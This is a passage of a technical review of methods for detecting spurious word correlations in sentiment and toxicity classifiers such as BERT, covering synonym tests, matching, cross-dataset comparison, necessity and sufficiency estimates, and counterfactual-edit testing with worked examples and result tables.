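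| delicious | toothsome | 95% | 86% | Still a suspect, wrongly |
| burgers | patties | 90% | 82% | Still a suspect, correctly |
| burgers | hamburgers | 90% | 89% | Removed from the suspects, wrongly |

"Toothsome" means delicious, but it may be too rare in the training data for a model to learn that. "Hamburgers" probably occurs in the same favourable reviews as "burgers", so it has the same accidental link to positive sentiment. Even if "hamburgers" never occurred in the training data, BERT may represent the two words so similarly that the link carries over. The test is therefore weakest when a spurious word has a very close synonym.

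Accuracy can also stay the same when predictions change. Suppose "burgers" occurs in 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, and the model labels 78 of the positive and 10 of the negative ones correctly. The substitution removes a false cue for positive sentiment, so the model gets six more positive reviews wrong and six more negative ones right. Accuracy is 88 percent both times, so the test drops "burgers" from its list of possibly spurious words, although 12 of the 100 predictions have changed. Counting changed predictions would avoid this problem and wouldn't require correct labels.

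A word may also make no difference to the predicted label because the rest of the review is clear enough. If a reviewer praises the food, the service and the price, the model will probably predict "positive" with or without "burgers". The test would then drop "burgers" from the list of suspect words, even if the model relies on it in less clear reviews. Measuring the change in the model's predicted probability would be more sensitive than checking whether the label changes.

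### Substitutes that change the meaning

The test also relies on automatically chosen synonyms to preserve the meaning of the text. Researchers have examined such synonyms mainly in work on adversarial attacks, in which a program swaps words until a classifier makes a mistake. These swaps are supposed to leave the meaning intact.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked 26,600 word swaps from an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. Only 20.2 percent used a synonym for the right sense, and 75.4 percent used one for a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would be acceptable, but WordNet also offers "urge", which belongs to another sense.

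Word vectors did worse by this standard. In a set of vectors designed for synonyms, a word's 30 nearest neighbours included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 synonyms in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. Chiang and Lee took all 30 neighbours without a similarity threshold, and they counted only WordNet synonyms, so their figures leave out some acceptable near-synonyms.

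Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 does not solve the problem, though. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate swaps from an attack that used the same threshold. Only 22 percent of the word pairs scored above "somewhat agree" on whether the swap generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and 24 percent did when people saw the words in context. For WordNet swaps, the figures were 21 percent without context and 13 percent with it.

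These results exaggerate the problem for the synonym test. An attack keeps the substitutes that fool the classifier, and bad substitutes are more likely to fool it, whereas Wang and colleagues average over all the synonyms they collect. For sentiment classification, a swap can also change the meaning somewhat without changing the opinion. *Double Perturbation* (2021), for example, gives more favourable results. Its annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. The sentiment stayed the same for 85 percent of the original texts, and for 71 percent of the altered versions on which the swap fooled the model.

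An odd substitute can make the model misclassify a review even when it preserves the opinion. Hauser and colleagues retrained BERT on reviews in which they had replaced important words with loosely similar ones. One attack succeeded in 90 percent of attempts against the original Yelp classifier, but in only 30 percent against the retrained one. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. Many of the original errors therefore seem to have come from unfamiliar wording. In a synonym test, such errors would make a genuine sentiment word look spurious.

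One way to correct for this is to run the test on clearly genuine words, such as "great" and "terrible", and see how much accuracy usually changes. If odd substitutes lower accuracy by four points for these words, a three-point drop for "ambitious" means little. The threshold δ could then reflect the quality of the synonyms.

A higher similarity threshold would also help, because Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept swaps between words with more similar vectors, but it would leave more words without a substitute. Another option is to choose substitutes that suit the sentence. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) describes a method for this, ConCat, which preserved the meaning needed for text classification better than the method it was compared with. But a substitute can fit a sentence and still reverse its sentiment, as when "bland" replaces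 "delicious", and people in Hauser and colleagues' study rated substitutes proposed by BERT even lower than the others.

### "Loaf", "ipod" and words without synonyms

Two of Wang and colleagues' own examples illustrate the problem. Replacing "bread" with "loaf", or "iPhone" with "ipod", changed the model's prediction. They take this as a sign that the original word was a shortcut.

"Bread" is the more convincing case. A loaf is bread, and neither word expresses an opinion, so a good classifier should make the same prediction for both. But "a slice of loaf" is odd English, and the odd phrasing may have changed the prediction. "Loaf" may also have an accidental link to complaints, for instance from unhappy buyers of loaf pans. A changed prediction shows that the model treats the two words differently, but not which one caused the error.

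The second swap changes the facts in the review, since an iPod and an iPhone are different products, but the test is still valid for this word. A favourable review should stay favourable if the reviewer had owned the other device, just as it should if another director's name replaced Spielberg's. Names and products can therefore be swapped for others of the same kind. This doesn't work for genuine sentiment words, because "bland" and "delicious" both describe taste but express opposite opinions. To choose a suitable substitute, the analyst needs to know roughly what kind of word is being replaced, which is close to what they were using the test to find out.

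"Spielberg" has no ordinary synonym. DBpedia can supply related names, but if a search finds nothing, there is no second accuracy to compare with the first, and the analyst has to decide whether to keep the word on the list of spurious words. Keeping names is reasonable, since few of them express an opinion. It is less reasonable to keep slang, misspellings and newly coined words of praise, which may be missing from a database even though reviewers use them often.

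### Matching similar sentences in one dataset

Wang and Culotta's method avoids the problem of absent words by working within a single dataset. It looks for sentences that are nearly the same except for the word being tested and compares the labels that people gave them. This comparison is close to Wang and Culotta's definition of a genuine word.

The method borrows an idea from medicine and the social sciences, where researchers who can't run an experiment compare treated people with similar untreated ones. Here the treatment is the presence of a word. Wang and Culotta take the five words before it and the five after it, and use BERT to turn this context into a vector. They then search for the sentence that has the most similar context but doesn't contain the word. With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the average treatment effect of a word w is

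τ(w) = (1/N) Σ (y(s) − y(s*))

where the sum covers the N sentences s that contain the word, s* is the best match for s, and y is the label.

One positive sentence in the film data begins "it's refreshing to see a movie that". Its match begins "it's rare to see a movie that" and is negative, so the pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. Another positive sentence contains "under the direction of spielberg", and its match contains "under the direction of kevin". Both are positive, so this pair contributes zero. If most pairs for a word resemble the first one, the word is probably a genuine sentiment word.

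The formula works only if the matches are good. Suppose 80 percent of the sentences containing a spurious word are positive, so their average label is 0.6. With perfect matches, the matched sentences have the same labels and the effect is zero. With random matches from a balanced dataset, the average label of the matched sentences is zero and the effect is 0.6. When matches are poor, the estimated treatment effect is therefore close to the simple correlation between word and label.

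Even a close match leaves out part of the sentence. The ten-word window excludes whatever follows "it's rare to see a movie that", and those words may make the sentence negative. Such errors should partly cancel across many pairs, but less so for a rare word, which has few pairs.

For this reason, Wang and Culotta don't rely on the treatment effect alone. They calculate several numbers for each word, including the average similarity of its matches, the effect for the five closest matches, the similarity of the closest positive and negative sentences, and the word's weight in the original sentiment classifier. They then train a second logistic regression, the word classifier, on hand-labelled words to learn which combinations of these numbers indicate a spurious word.

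In the word classifier for film reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a coefficient of 1.3, compared with 0.8 for the treatment effect. Closer matches made the classifier more likely to label a word genuine. Wang and Culotta regard match quality as useful evidence in its own right. This may be partly because an adjective like "refreshing" appears in common phrases that are easy to match, while a name appears in more varied ones. If so, the classifier partly learns to recognise kinds of words, which would work less well for a spurious adjective such as "animated".

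### Results of the matching method

Wang and Culotta tested the word classifier on two review datasets and two datasets of texts labelled for toxicity. The AUC measures how well the classifier ranks spurious words above genuine ones. The last column shows results when the classifier was trained on the other dataset for the same task.

| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC, same dataset | AUC, transferred |
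|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

An AUC of 0.66 to 0.82 is clearly better than guessing, and simple counting would have helped little because all the words were chosen for their strong correlation with a label. But on film reviews, the classifier still ranks a genuine word as more suspicious than a spurious one in about 22 percent of pairs.

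Transfer to a new dataset worked surprisingly well. The score fell for film reviews and toxic comments but rose for Kindle reviews and toxic tweets. The paper's text describes the tweets as the exception that got worse, but its table shows a lower score for the comments instead. Transfer is possible because numbers such as match similarity have the same meaning in any domain, unlike the words themselves. An analyst could therefore label a few hundred words once and reuse the classifier on later datasets.

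Trained on Kindle words, the classifier correctly rated "spielberg", "russian" and "cinema" as probably spurious in film reviews, and "refreshing", "heartbreaking" and "wonderful" as more likely genuine. But the five words it rated most likely to be spurious included "intelligent" and "visceral", which film critics often use as praise. Wang and Culotta attribute many of the errors to small samples, because some genuine words occur too rarely to have good matches. A word can therefore be too rare to judge even when the method doesn't use a second dataset.

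Wang and Culotta also used the word classifier's ranking to choose which words to delete when testing on misleading texts, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg. On film reviews, this improved results on these texts clearly more than deleting random words did, so the benefit didn't come merely from using fewer words. On Kindle reviews, the ranking from a word classifier trained on film words worked better than that from one trained on Kindle words. For toxicity, accuracy on the misleading texts rose by up to 20 percentage points for comments and 30 for tweets.

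## When spurious words pass as genuine

Cross-dataset comparison can also miss spurious words. If a spurious word goes with the same label in both datasets, its importance scores are similar, so the difference between them is close to zero and the word is not flagged. This error is harder to notice than wrongly flagging a genuine word like "delicious", because a person who reviews the list of flagged words can correct a wrong entry but won't see a word that is missing from it.

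### How a shared correlation cancels

As a simplification, treat a word's rescaled importance on a dataset as the sum of a part g that comes from the opinion the word expresses, a part s from an accidental correlation present in both datasets, and a part d from one present only in that dataset. The difference between datasets A and B is then

(g + s + d_A) − (g + s + d_B) = d_A − d_B

The subtraction removes both g and s, so a small difference can mean either that a word expresses an opinion or that the two datasets share an accidental correlation. The scores below are invented for a case where unhappy customers of both restaurants and hotels tend to mention the manager.

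| Word | Restaurants | Hotels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| manager | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| burgers | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Ravuru and Srivastava object that Wang and colleagues' method assumes a spurious pattern is absent from at least one reference dataset, which is rarely true when biases come from shared annotation protocols. In natural language inference, for example, Joshi and colleagues note that crowdworkers who have to write a contradiction tend to negate the original sentence. Two datasets written to the same instructions will probably both link "not" with contradiction, and comparing them would make that link look like part of the task.

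The objection is slightly too strong, because a spurious word only has to matter clearly less in the reference dataset to be detected. If "manager" scored 0.45 for hotels, the difference would be 0.37, which would distinguish it from "great". But an analyst usually checks only the top of the list, where words that hardly occur in the reference dataset tend to appear. An artefact that the two datasets partly share can therefore also go undetected.

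Adding reference datasets helps only if at least one of them lacks the correlation. If "manager" scores 0.79, 0.76 and 0.15 on three references, subtracting the lowest score gives 0.67 and identifies the word as spurious, while subtracting the average gives only 0.25.

### Kitchen goods, electronics and other reviews

Sentiment labels often come from the star ratings that reviewers attach to their own texts, so those reviews aren't written to fit a label. The objection that a shared annotation protocol can put the same spurious cues in different datasets is therefore weaker for sentiment than for natural language inference. But sentiment datasets can still share spurious cues for other reasons.

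Kitchen and electronics reviews both come from Amazon. The words that Wang and colleagues found most important in the kitchen reviews include "Pyrex", "Bought", "Arrived" and "Recommend". "Pyrex" should matter much less in electronics reviews, so comparing the two datasets can identify it as spurious. "Bought" and "Arrived" could appear in a review of anything sold online. If "Arrived" is associated with one label in kitchen reviews, perhaps because of how people describe deliveries, it is probably associated with the same label in electronics reviews. The comparison would then treat both "Arrived" and "Recommend" as genuine, although only "Recommend" expresses an opinion.

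Comparing kitchen reviews with film reviews would probably expose "Arrived" as spurious, but would also wrongly flag more words like "sturdy". This prediction is untested.

Datasets can also share a labelling shortcut. Wang and Culotta split Kindle reviews into sentences and gave each sentence the label of the whole review. They checked 500 sentences by hand and found 484 labels correct, but even a sentence that only describes the plot gets a label. If analysts build two datasets this way, words from such neutral sentences can correlate with the labels by accident in both.

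The known examples of spurious sentiment words mostly differ between datasets. Wang and Culotta's word classifier rated "russian", "benigni" and "animated" among the five words most likely to be spurious in film reviews. For Kindle reviews, the top five included "boy", "girl" and "teaches", and no word was on both lists. Even a very common word can correlate with sentiment in one dataset but not in another. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, cite an earlier finding that "and" correlates more strongly with praise than "excellent" does in one collection of film reviews, and they add that it does not correlate with praise in Kindle reviews. The labels of both datasets together provide plenty of evidence to detect such a difference.

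These examples are weak evidence that shared artefacts are rare in sentiment data, because the lists are short and a method that looks for differences between datasets, like Wang and colleagues', can't find an artefact the datasets share.

### Identity terms in toxicity data

The problem looks more serious for toxic comments. Names of ethnic groups are linked to toxicity because people harass these groups on many websites, so the link is likely to recur wherever such comments are collected.

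Wang and Culotta's two toxicity datasets illustrate this. One contains comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which up to ten people rated for toxicity. The other contains tweets found by searching for keywords from a hate speech database, which people then labelled. The platforms and collection methods differ, so comparing the datasets should catch many spurious words that are specific to one of them. For instance, the word that their classifier rated most likely to be spurious in the tweets was "edkrassen", which is harmless and apparently a user name. But if harassers on both platforms attack the same groups, the names of those groups will score high in both datasets and pass as genuine, so the comparison would fail to remove a harmful correlation.

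A better reference dataset would contain many friendly or neutral mentions of these groups, such as discussions among their own members. It would also need correct labels. A biased model would label many of the harmless mentions toxic, so the groups' names would look important there too, as "patio" did in the hotel reviews.

### Necessity and sufficiency

"Not" also matters in nearly every sentiment dataset, but it isn't a shared artefact, because it is necessary for the label, though not sufficient. Joshi and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency as probabilities, taken from the theory of causation. Both concern what would happen to the label if a word were different and the rest of the text stayed the same.

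- The probability of necessity looks at texts that contain the word and have the label. It is the probability that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced it.
- The probability of sufficiency looks at texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label.

Joshi and colleagues average both quantities over the contexts in which they apply. Their examples can be arranged as follows.

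| Word | Label | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | positive | zero | zero |
| not | negative | high | low |
| brilliant | positive | depends on the rest of the review | high |

Replacing "Titanic" with another film title, such as "Ip Man", doesn't change a review's sentiment label, and neither does adding "Titanic" to a review. Removing "not" from "not good" reverses the label. Adding "the movie is brilliant" to a neutral review is likely to make it positive. Joshi and colleagues don't give a necessity for "brilliant", meaning how likely the label is to change when the word is replaced, but it must vary between reviews. Replacing the word could easily change the label of a one-line review, while in a long favourable review the remaining praise would usually keep the label positive.

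These are averages, and individual texts can differ from them. "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" is praise only because of the film it names, so "Titanic" is necessary there. The sufficiency of "not" also depends on its position. Replacing "so" with "not" in "this film is so good" makes the sentence negative, but putting "not" at most positions in a long review has no such effect, which is presumably why its average sufficiency is low.

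Both quantities concern texts that nobody has written, so someone has to create and label those texts. Joshi and colleagues tried this for natural language inference. They had a language model replace the feature in question with something else that fitted, then labeled the results themselves. From 20 examples, they estimated a necessity of 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and zero for an irrelevant punctuation mark. Twenty examples give only a rough estimate, but the gap between negation and punctuation is large.

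### Why stability can't reveal over-reliance on "not"

Suppose 80 of 100 film-review sentences containing "not" are negative and 20 are positive, as in "not bad". One model uses the whole phrase and labels every sentence correctly. A cruder model predicts "negative" for every sentence containing "not". Assume both models give the word attention of 0.2 and predict their labels with probability 0.9, so each occurrence contributes 0.18 or −0.18. The table shows the absolute value of the average contribution and omits the later steps of Wang and colleagues' calculation.

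| Model | Films, 80% negative | Restaurants, 80% negative | Restaurants, 50% negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the phrase | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0 |
| Predicts "negative" after every "not" | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If restaurant reviewers use "not" just as film reviewers do, the difference is zero for both models, and the comparison doesn't distinguish them. The result is worse if half of the restaurant sentences with "not" are positive, because the competent model's average then falls to zero and "not" looks like a cue that matters only for films. Meanwhile, the crude model's average stays at 0.18, so its use of "not" looks perfectly stable.

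Replacing the word doesn't show whether it is spurious either. A good model should flip its prediction when an analyst changes "not" to "also". Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the word is sufficient for the model's prediction, by collecting texts that all contain it but have different labels. For example, a sentiment classifier should label "not good" negative and "not bad" positive.

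But changing the label while keeping "not" means changing other words, and the model may fail because of those. Joshi and colleagues measured how large this problem can be for word overlap in inference, another feature that is necessary but not sufficient. They trained models on MNLI, a large inference dataset, and tested them on pairs in which one sentence doesn't follow from the other despite sharing most of its words. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, classified 93.6 percent of such pairs from MNLI correctly, but only 56.2 percent of those from HANS, a dataset designed to expose reliance on overlap. For BERT, the figures were 82.5 and 12.9 percent. Part of the gap may come from unfamiliar grammar, because HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive.

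The distinction also affects how an analyst treats a suspect word. Hiding "Titanic" from a sentiment classifier does no harm, but hiding "not" makes "not good" look like "good". When Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap from RoBERTa's internal representation, accuracy fell sharply on pairs where overlap was misleading. Removing information about the irrelevant punctuation mark made little difference.

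### Estimating both probabilities for each word

Cheng and colleagues automatically estimate necessity and sufficiency for sentiment words from one labelled dataset. They developed the method because a word's treatment effect, which Wang and Culotta estimate by matching, shrinks when a text contains several opinion words. If a review calls a film "excellent and marvelous", removing "excellent" hardly changes the verdict. In Kindle reviews, the average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the rest of the text contained equally many positive and negative words, and 0.239 when it contained three more positive words than negative ones. A fixed threshold could therefore discard genuine words just because they tend to occur together.

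Their estimate uses two probabilities, each given the rest of the text: p₁ that the text is positive if it contains the word, and p₀ that it is positive if it doesn't. For a word that favours the positive label, their formulas simplify to

necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The numerator is the treatment effect. It equals the share of texts that are positive only because of the word, provided the word never turns a positive text negative. Dividing by p₁ gives the share of positive texts with the word that needed it. Dividing by 1 − p₀ gives the share of negative texts without the word that it would make positive. Invented values for "excellent" show how the two behave:

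| Rest of the review | p₀ | p₁ | Effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Mixed | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Favourable | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

In a favourable review, both the effect and the necessity are tiny, but the sufficiency remains high. Adding sufficiency to the score therefore reduces the problem Cheng and colleagues describe, while necessity alone would not.

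This approach can in principle catch an artefact that datasets share. If the rest of a review makes a complaint clear, the probability that the review is positive might be 0.05 with or without "manager", so both scores are zero, even if "manager" goes with complaints in other datasets too. But the approach assumes that the rest of the text accounts for everything that links the word to the label, which may not hold. "We spoke to the manager" contains no other sign of displeasure, so "manager" would still appear to affect the label.

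The full method has three stages. A first classifier picks out candidate words, the formulas score them, and the analyst treats the best-scoring 20 percent or so as genuine. A new classifier then learns from the labels and from an additional objective. It should represent a text in nearly the same way after losing its spurious words, but differently after losing its genuine ones. (As printed, the formula for this objective has the opposite sign, which is presumably a misprint.)

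Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on food reviews, long film reviews from IMDB or the film sentences of SST-2, and tested each on the other two collections. With BERT, the method improved accuracy in all six pairings of training and test collections, by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The average gain was 1.8 points with both RoBERTa and ALBERT. The method also beat every alternative way of estimating a word's effect, including matching, in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and datasets. With BERT, it beat matching by an average of 1.1 points.

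These gains are consistent but modest, and they depend on both the additional training objective and the choice of words. The word identification test is more direct. Cheng and colleagues report that their method has the highest AUC with every model and dataset, with a value above 0.8 for ALBERT on SST-2. A language model produced the reference labels for that test, and people then checked them. If the checkers tended to accept its suggestions, the test partly measures agreement with another model's labeling of sentiment words.

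The formulas require a word to shift the sentiment of every text in the same direction, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "not", "never" and "hardly" may not do so. Suppose "not" reverses the sentiment of every sentence, and half of all sentences are positive whether or not they contain it. Pooled over all contexts, p₁ and p₀ are both 0.5, so the formulas give a necessity of zero when the true value is one. An analyst who trusted the estimate would wrongly class "not" as spurious, like "Titanic".

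Rare words are another difficulty. In *Text Embedding as Treatment*, a follow-up to this work, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues say that treating a word as simply present or absent makes the results less reliable for rare words and hard to extend to new ones. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification* (2024) calculates necessity and sufficiency for the features in a model's last layer instead of for individual words, then retrains that layer to rely on the features that score well. This could cover cues that no single word expresses, but such features are harder to inspect than a list of words.

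### Testing a pattern by editing it out

Ravuru and Srivastava's own method, UNMASK, also works without a reference dataset. It looks for patterns that go with a label in the training data and then checks whether the model's predictions change when a rewrite removes a pattern but keeps the correct label. Such a rewrite is a counterfactual edit. The procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, reads training texts in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five superficial patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns "true" or "false" for any text, such as a test for the presence of certain words.
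2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the software merges patterns that are nearly the same.
3. The software applies the patterns to 5,000 labelled texts. On 70 percent of them, it tests whether each pattern goes with a label more often than chance would explain, allowing for the number of tests. The result must hold on the other 30 percent. The software ranks the survivors by strength, frequency and precision, and keeps ten.
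4. It then examines texts that contain a pattern but have a different correct label from the one that the pattern suggests. If the model still chooses the suggested label more often than it does for texts without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the last step.
5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be.

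For each pair of texts, the software calculates

Δp = p(suggested label, edited text) − p(suggested label, original text)

Ravuru and Srivastava consider a pattern exploited if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Rewriting a sentence to remove a suspect word involves no subtraction across datasets, so an artefact they share can't cancel out. If a classifier linked "manager" with complaints, for example, one could rewrite "the manager greeted us warmly" as "we got a warm greeting" and see whether the prediction became more positive.

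The method can also detect over-reliance on necessary words. Step 4 uses texts where "not" is misleading, and step 5 keeps the contradiction but expresses it without a negation word. A model that understands the sentences should not be affected by this change. In natural language inference, removing negation words from the second sentence lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average. Removing high word overlap lowered its probability for "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) by 11 to 15 points.

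BERT depended on nine of the ten inference patterns, but RoBERTa depended on only six. Comparing word and label statistics across datasets could not have predicted this difference, because both models learned from the same data, with the same correlations.

Only one of the ten patterns failed the test for exploitation in both models, but the evidence that the models don't use it is weaker than it looks. The pattern combined words like "always" in one sentence with words like "never" in the other, and it had the strongest link to its label. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation words did, but with only 27 edited pairs, the test had little chance of confirming an effect of that size. Ravuru and Srivastava nevertheless treat the pattern as a strong correlation that the models don't use.

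### What the sentiment result means

Ravuru and Srivastava's sentiment experiment, in which BERT barely reacted to the edits, used SST-2 and IMDB. The procedure selected ten patterns from each dataset, all consisting mainly of opinion words. One IMDB pattern was the presence of "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible". The odds of a negative label were 6.7 times as high in reviews with at least one of these words as in reviews with none.

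| | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns selected | 10 | 10 |
| Average odds ratio | 4.94 | 5.14 |
| Patterns with enough texts to test | 5 | 8 |
| Patterns that BERT exploited | 0 | 0 |
| Average change in probability, in points | 0.26 | 0.67 |

The changes here were close to zero, so a shortage of texts is not the main explanation. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the test works, but they also write that the models have learned to ignore these correlations.

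That last statement goes too far. The edited reviews kept their opinions, so BERT's steady predictions show only that it could detect those opinions about as well in the new wording as in the original. In another experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions linked to these patterns from BERT's internal representation, and accuracy on IMDB fell from 92 to 72 percent. BERT's accuracy evidently depends on the information such words carry, but not on any particular word.

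The procedure also tested hardly any spurious words. GPT-4o was instructed to propose only patterns that are not essential to the task, yet the selected patterns consisted of words like "excellent" and "awful". Names had little chance of selection, because a director's name would probably have to be about as common as the rarest pattern that survived on SST-2. That pattern, a group of phrases such as "not enough" and "too much", occurred in 0.8 percent of negative sentences, or about 20 of the 2,500 in the sample.

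The results differ for toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava used CivilComments, a collection of online comments, and found that BERT and RoBERTa exploited all ten selected patterns. Removing religious, ethnic or sexual identity terms lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. This is strong evidence of a correlation between identity terms and toxicity that a comparison of two toxicity datasets might miss.

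But the largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Wang and Culotta's word classifier rated both words as genuine signs of toxicity, and most people would agree. So genuine words can fail this test in one task and pass it in another, possibly because a reviewer can condemn a film in many ways, whereas a comment without its insult is often milder, though it may still be toxic. The model's lower probability would then be partly justified. The test measures whether predictions depend on particular wording, and a person still has to decide whether that dependence is appropriate.

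The size of these drops is also uncertain. When a comment contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so an edit that deleted an ethnic term may also have deleted an insult. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each figure as an upper limit on the effect of a single pattern. In a stricter version that removed one pattern at a time, BERT still counted as exploiting nine of the ten, including insults but not interjections.

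The results depend on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer checked 100 of them and found that 94 preserved the correct label, 45 of 50 for inference and 49 of 50 for toxicity. The check did not include sentiment. Even a correct edit may change the length, tone or style of a text along with the pattern, and any of these could affect the prediction. The procedure also can't find cues that are hard to detect with code, such as a topic or a way of writing, so it would miss a classifier's learned association between a chatty style and praise.

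## How well the method did in tests

Nobody has a complete list of the spurious words in a real collection of reviews, so Wang and colleagues checked their rankings by asking people to judge the top-ranked words. They also tested whether their method could find gendered words in biographies, and whether masking spurious words (hiding them from the model) improved classifiers.

### The judges and their question

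Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged each word. They saw several sentences containing the word and answered yes or no to the question "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". If the answer differed between sentences, they gave the answer that was true for most. A "no" counted as evidence that the word was spurious.

The judges agreed fairly well. Their intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between words, was 0.72. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether this figure describes a single judge or the average of three. If it describes the average, the figure for a single judge would be about 0.46. In a separate check on 25 words, judges saw every sentence containing the word instead of only five, and the answers agreed in 84 percent of cases.

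It is easier to judge whether a word is spurious for "burgers" than for some other words. The judges confirmed "cannot" as spurious in Yelp reviews, although it can reverse the meaning of an opinion just as "not" can. They also confirmed "recycled" as spurious in film reviews, where critics presumably often use it to complain about a stale plot.

### What each step added

Wang and colleagues report precision at k, the share of the k top-ranked words that the judges confirmed as spurious. The table converts their figures to numbers of words.

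| Dataset | Words judged | Confirmed after scoring | After the comparison | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| SST-2 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Yelp | 10 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Yelp | 20 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Yelp | 50 | 9 | 15 | 28 |
| Amazon kitchen | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Amazon kitchen | 20 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Amazon kitchen | 50 | 39 | 50 | 50 |

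Precision, measured over 50 words, rose on SST-2 from 0.02 to 0.04 after the dataset comparison and to 0.32 after the synonym test. On Yelp, it rose from 0.18 to 0.30 and then to 0.56. On the kitchen reviews, it rose from 0.78 to 1.00 after the comparison and stayed there. Wang and colleagues conclude that precision improves consistently with each step, but the comparison added only one correct word in 50 on SST-2, compared with six on Yelp and 11 on the kitchen reviews. The synonym test added 14 on SST-2 and 13 on Yelp.

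With only 50 words per list, a gain of one word means nothing, and even the gain of six on Yelp could be due to chance. The gain of 11 on the kitchen reviews is hard to explain by chance, so the comparison clearly helped on one of the three datasets.

That dataset was also the easiest. Scoring alone had already put words like "utensils", "thermometer" and "Cuisinart" near the top, along with general ones like "Definitely" and "Recommend". The general words also appear in electronics reviews, so subtracting their importance there moves them down the list. After the subtraction, the judges rated all of the remaining top 50 words as spurious.

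Restaurant reviewers probably use top SST-2 words like "impeccable" and "exhilarating" less than film critics do, so these words stay near the top when film reviews are compared with Yelp reviews. The problem with "delicious" therefore affects many words, and the judges still considered 48 of the 50 top-ranked words genuine after the comparison.

The synonym test only removes words from the list, so lower-ranked words move up. The top 50 for SST-2 contained two confirmed words after the comparison and 16 in the final list. At least 14 of those 16 therefore ranked below 50th after the comparison, and an analyst who read only the top 50 at that stage would have missed them.

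The comparison may still have helped by moving spurious words far enough up the list for the synonym test to reach them. Checking this would require running the synonym test directly on the importance ranking, without the comparison, and Wang and colleagues do not report doing so. They do show that replacing attention with integrated gradients makes little difference to the final precision, but that result concerns the scoring step rather than the comparison.

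### What precision leaves out

Most words in a restaurant review, such as "table", "waiter" or "Tuesday", don't determine its sentiment. The judges would presumably have answered "no" for these too, and each "no" would have raised precision. Randomly chosen words from Yelp reviews could therefore have scored above the method's 0.56, and randomly chosen words from film reviews would almost certainly have scored above its 0.32. Wang and colleagues don't report a random baseline.

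The words in the final top 50 differ from a random selection because they have high importance scores. The rescaled scores of the confirmed words among them averaged 0.85 on SST-2, 0.87 on Yelp and 0.95 on the kitchen reviews. Precision is therefore informative only if the importance scores are reasonably accurate, which the judges couldn't check. Any step that replaced important words with arbitrary ones would also raise precision. The average importance of the confirmed SST-2 words fell from 0.93 to 0.85 with the synonym test, so some of the gain in precision might have come from moving down the list to less important words.

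Precision also doesn't show how many spurious words the method missed. Wang and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of spurious words that a method finds, for sentiment. Even with 50 out of 50 correct on the kitchen reviews, the method could have missed hundreds of spurious words, including any that kitchen and electronics reviews share. They could have checked recall at least roughly against the 90 film-review words that Wang and Culotta's annotators had marked as spurious.

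Inserting spurious words into a dataset gives testers a complete list of the words a method should find. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* did this with actors' names, using GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. When about 0.3 percent of the training reviews contained such a name, accuracy on test reviews where the name was misleading was 33 points lower than on the same reviews with their original names. Accuracy on such reviews still fell by 4 points when the name was in only 0.1 percent of the training reviews and a fifth of its occurrences were under the other label.

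The same technique would suit tests of cross-dataset comparison. An analyst could insert names into one of two datasets and count how many the comparison finds, then insert them into both and count how many it misses. Because names that occur in only about 25 reviews have a strong effect, it is also important to know how many names the penalty for rare words causes the comparison to miss.

### Gendered words in biographies

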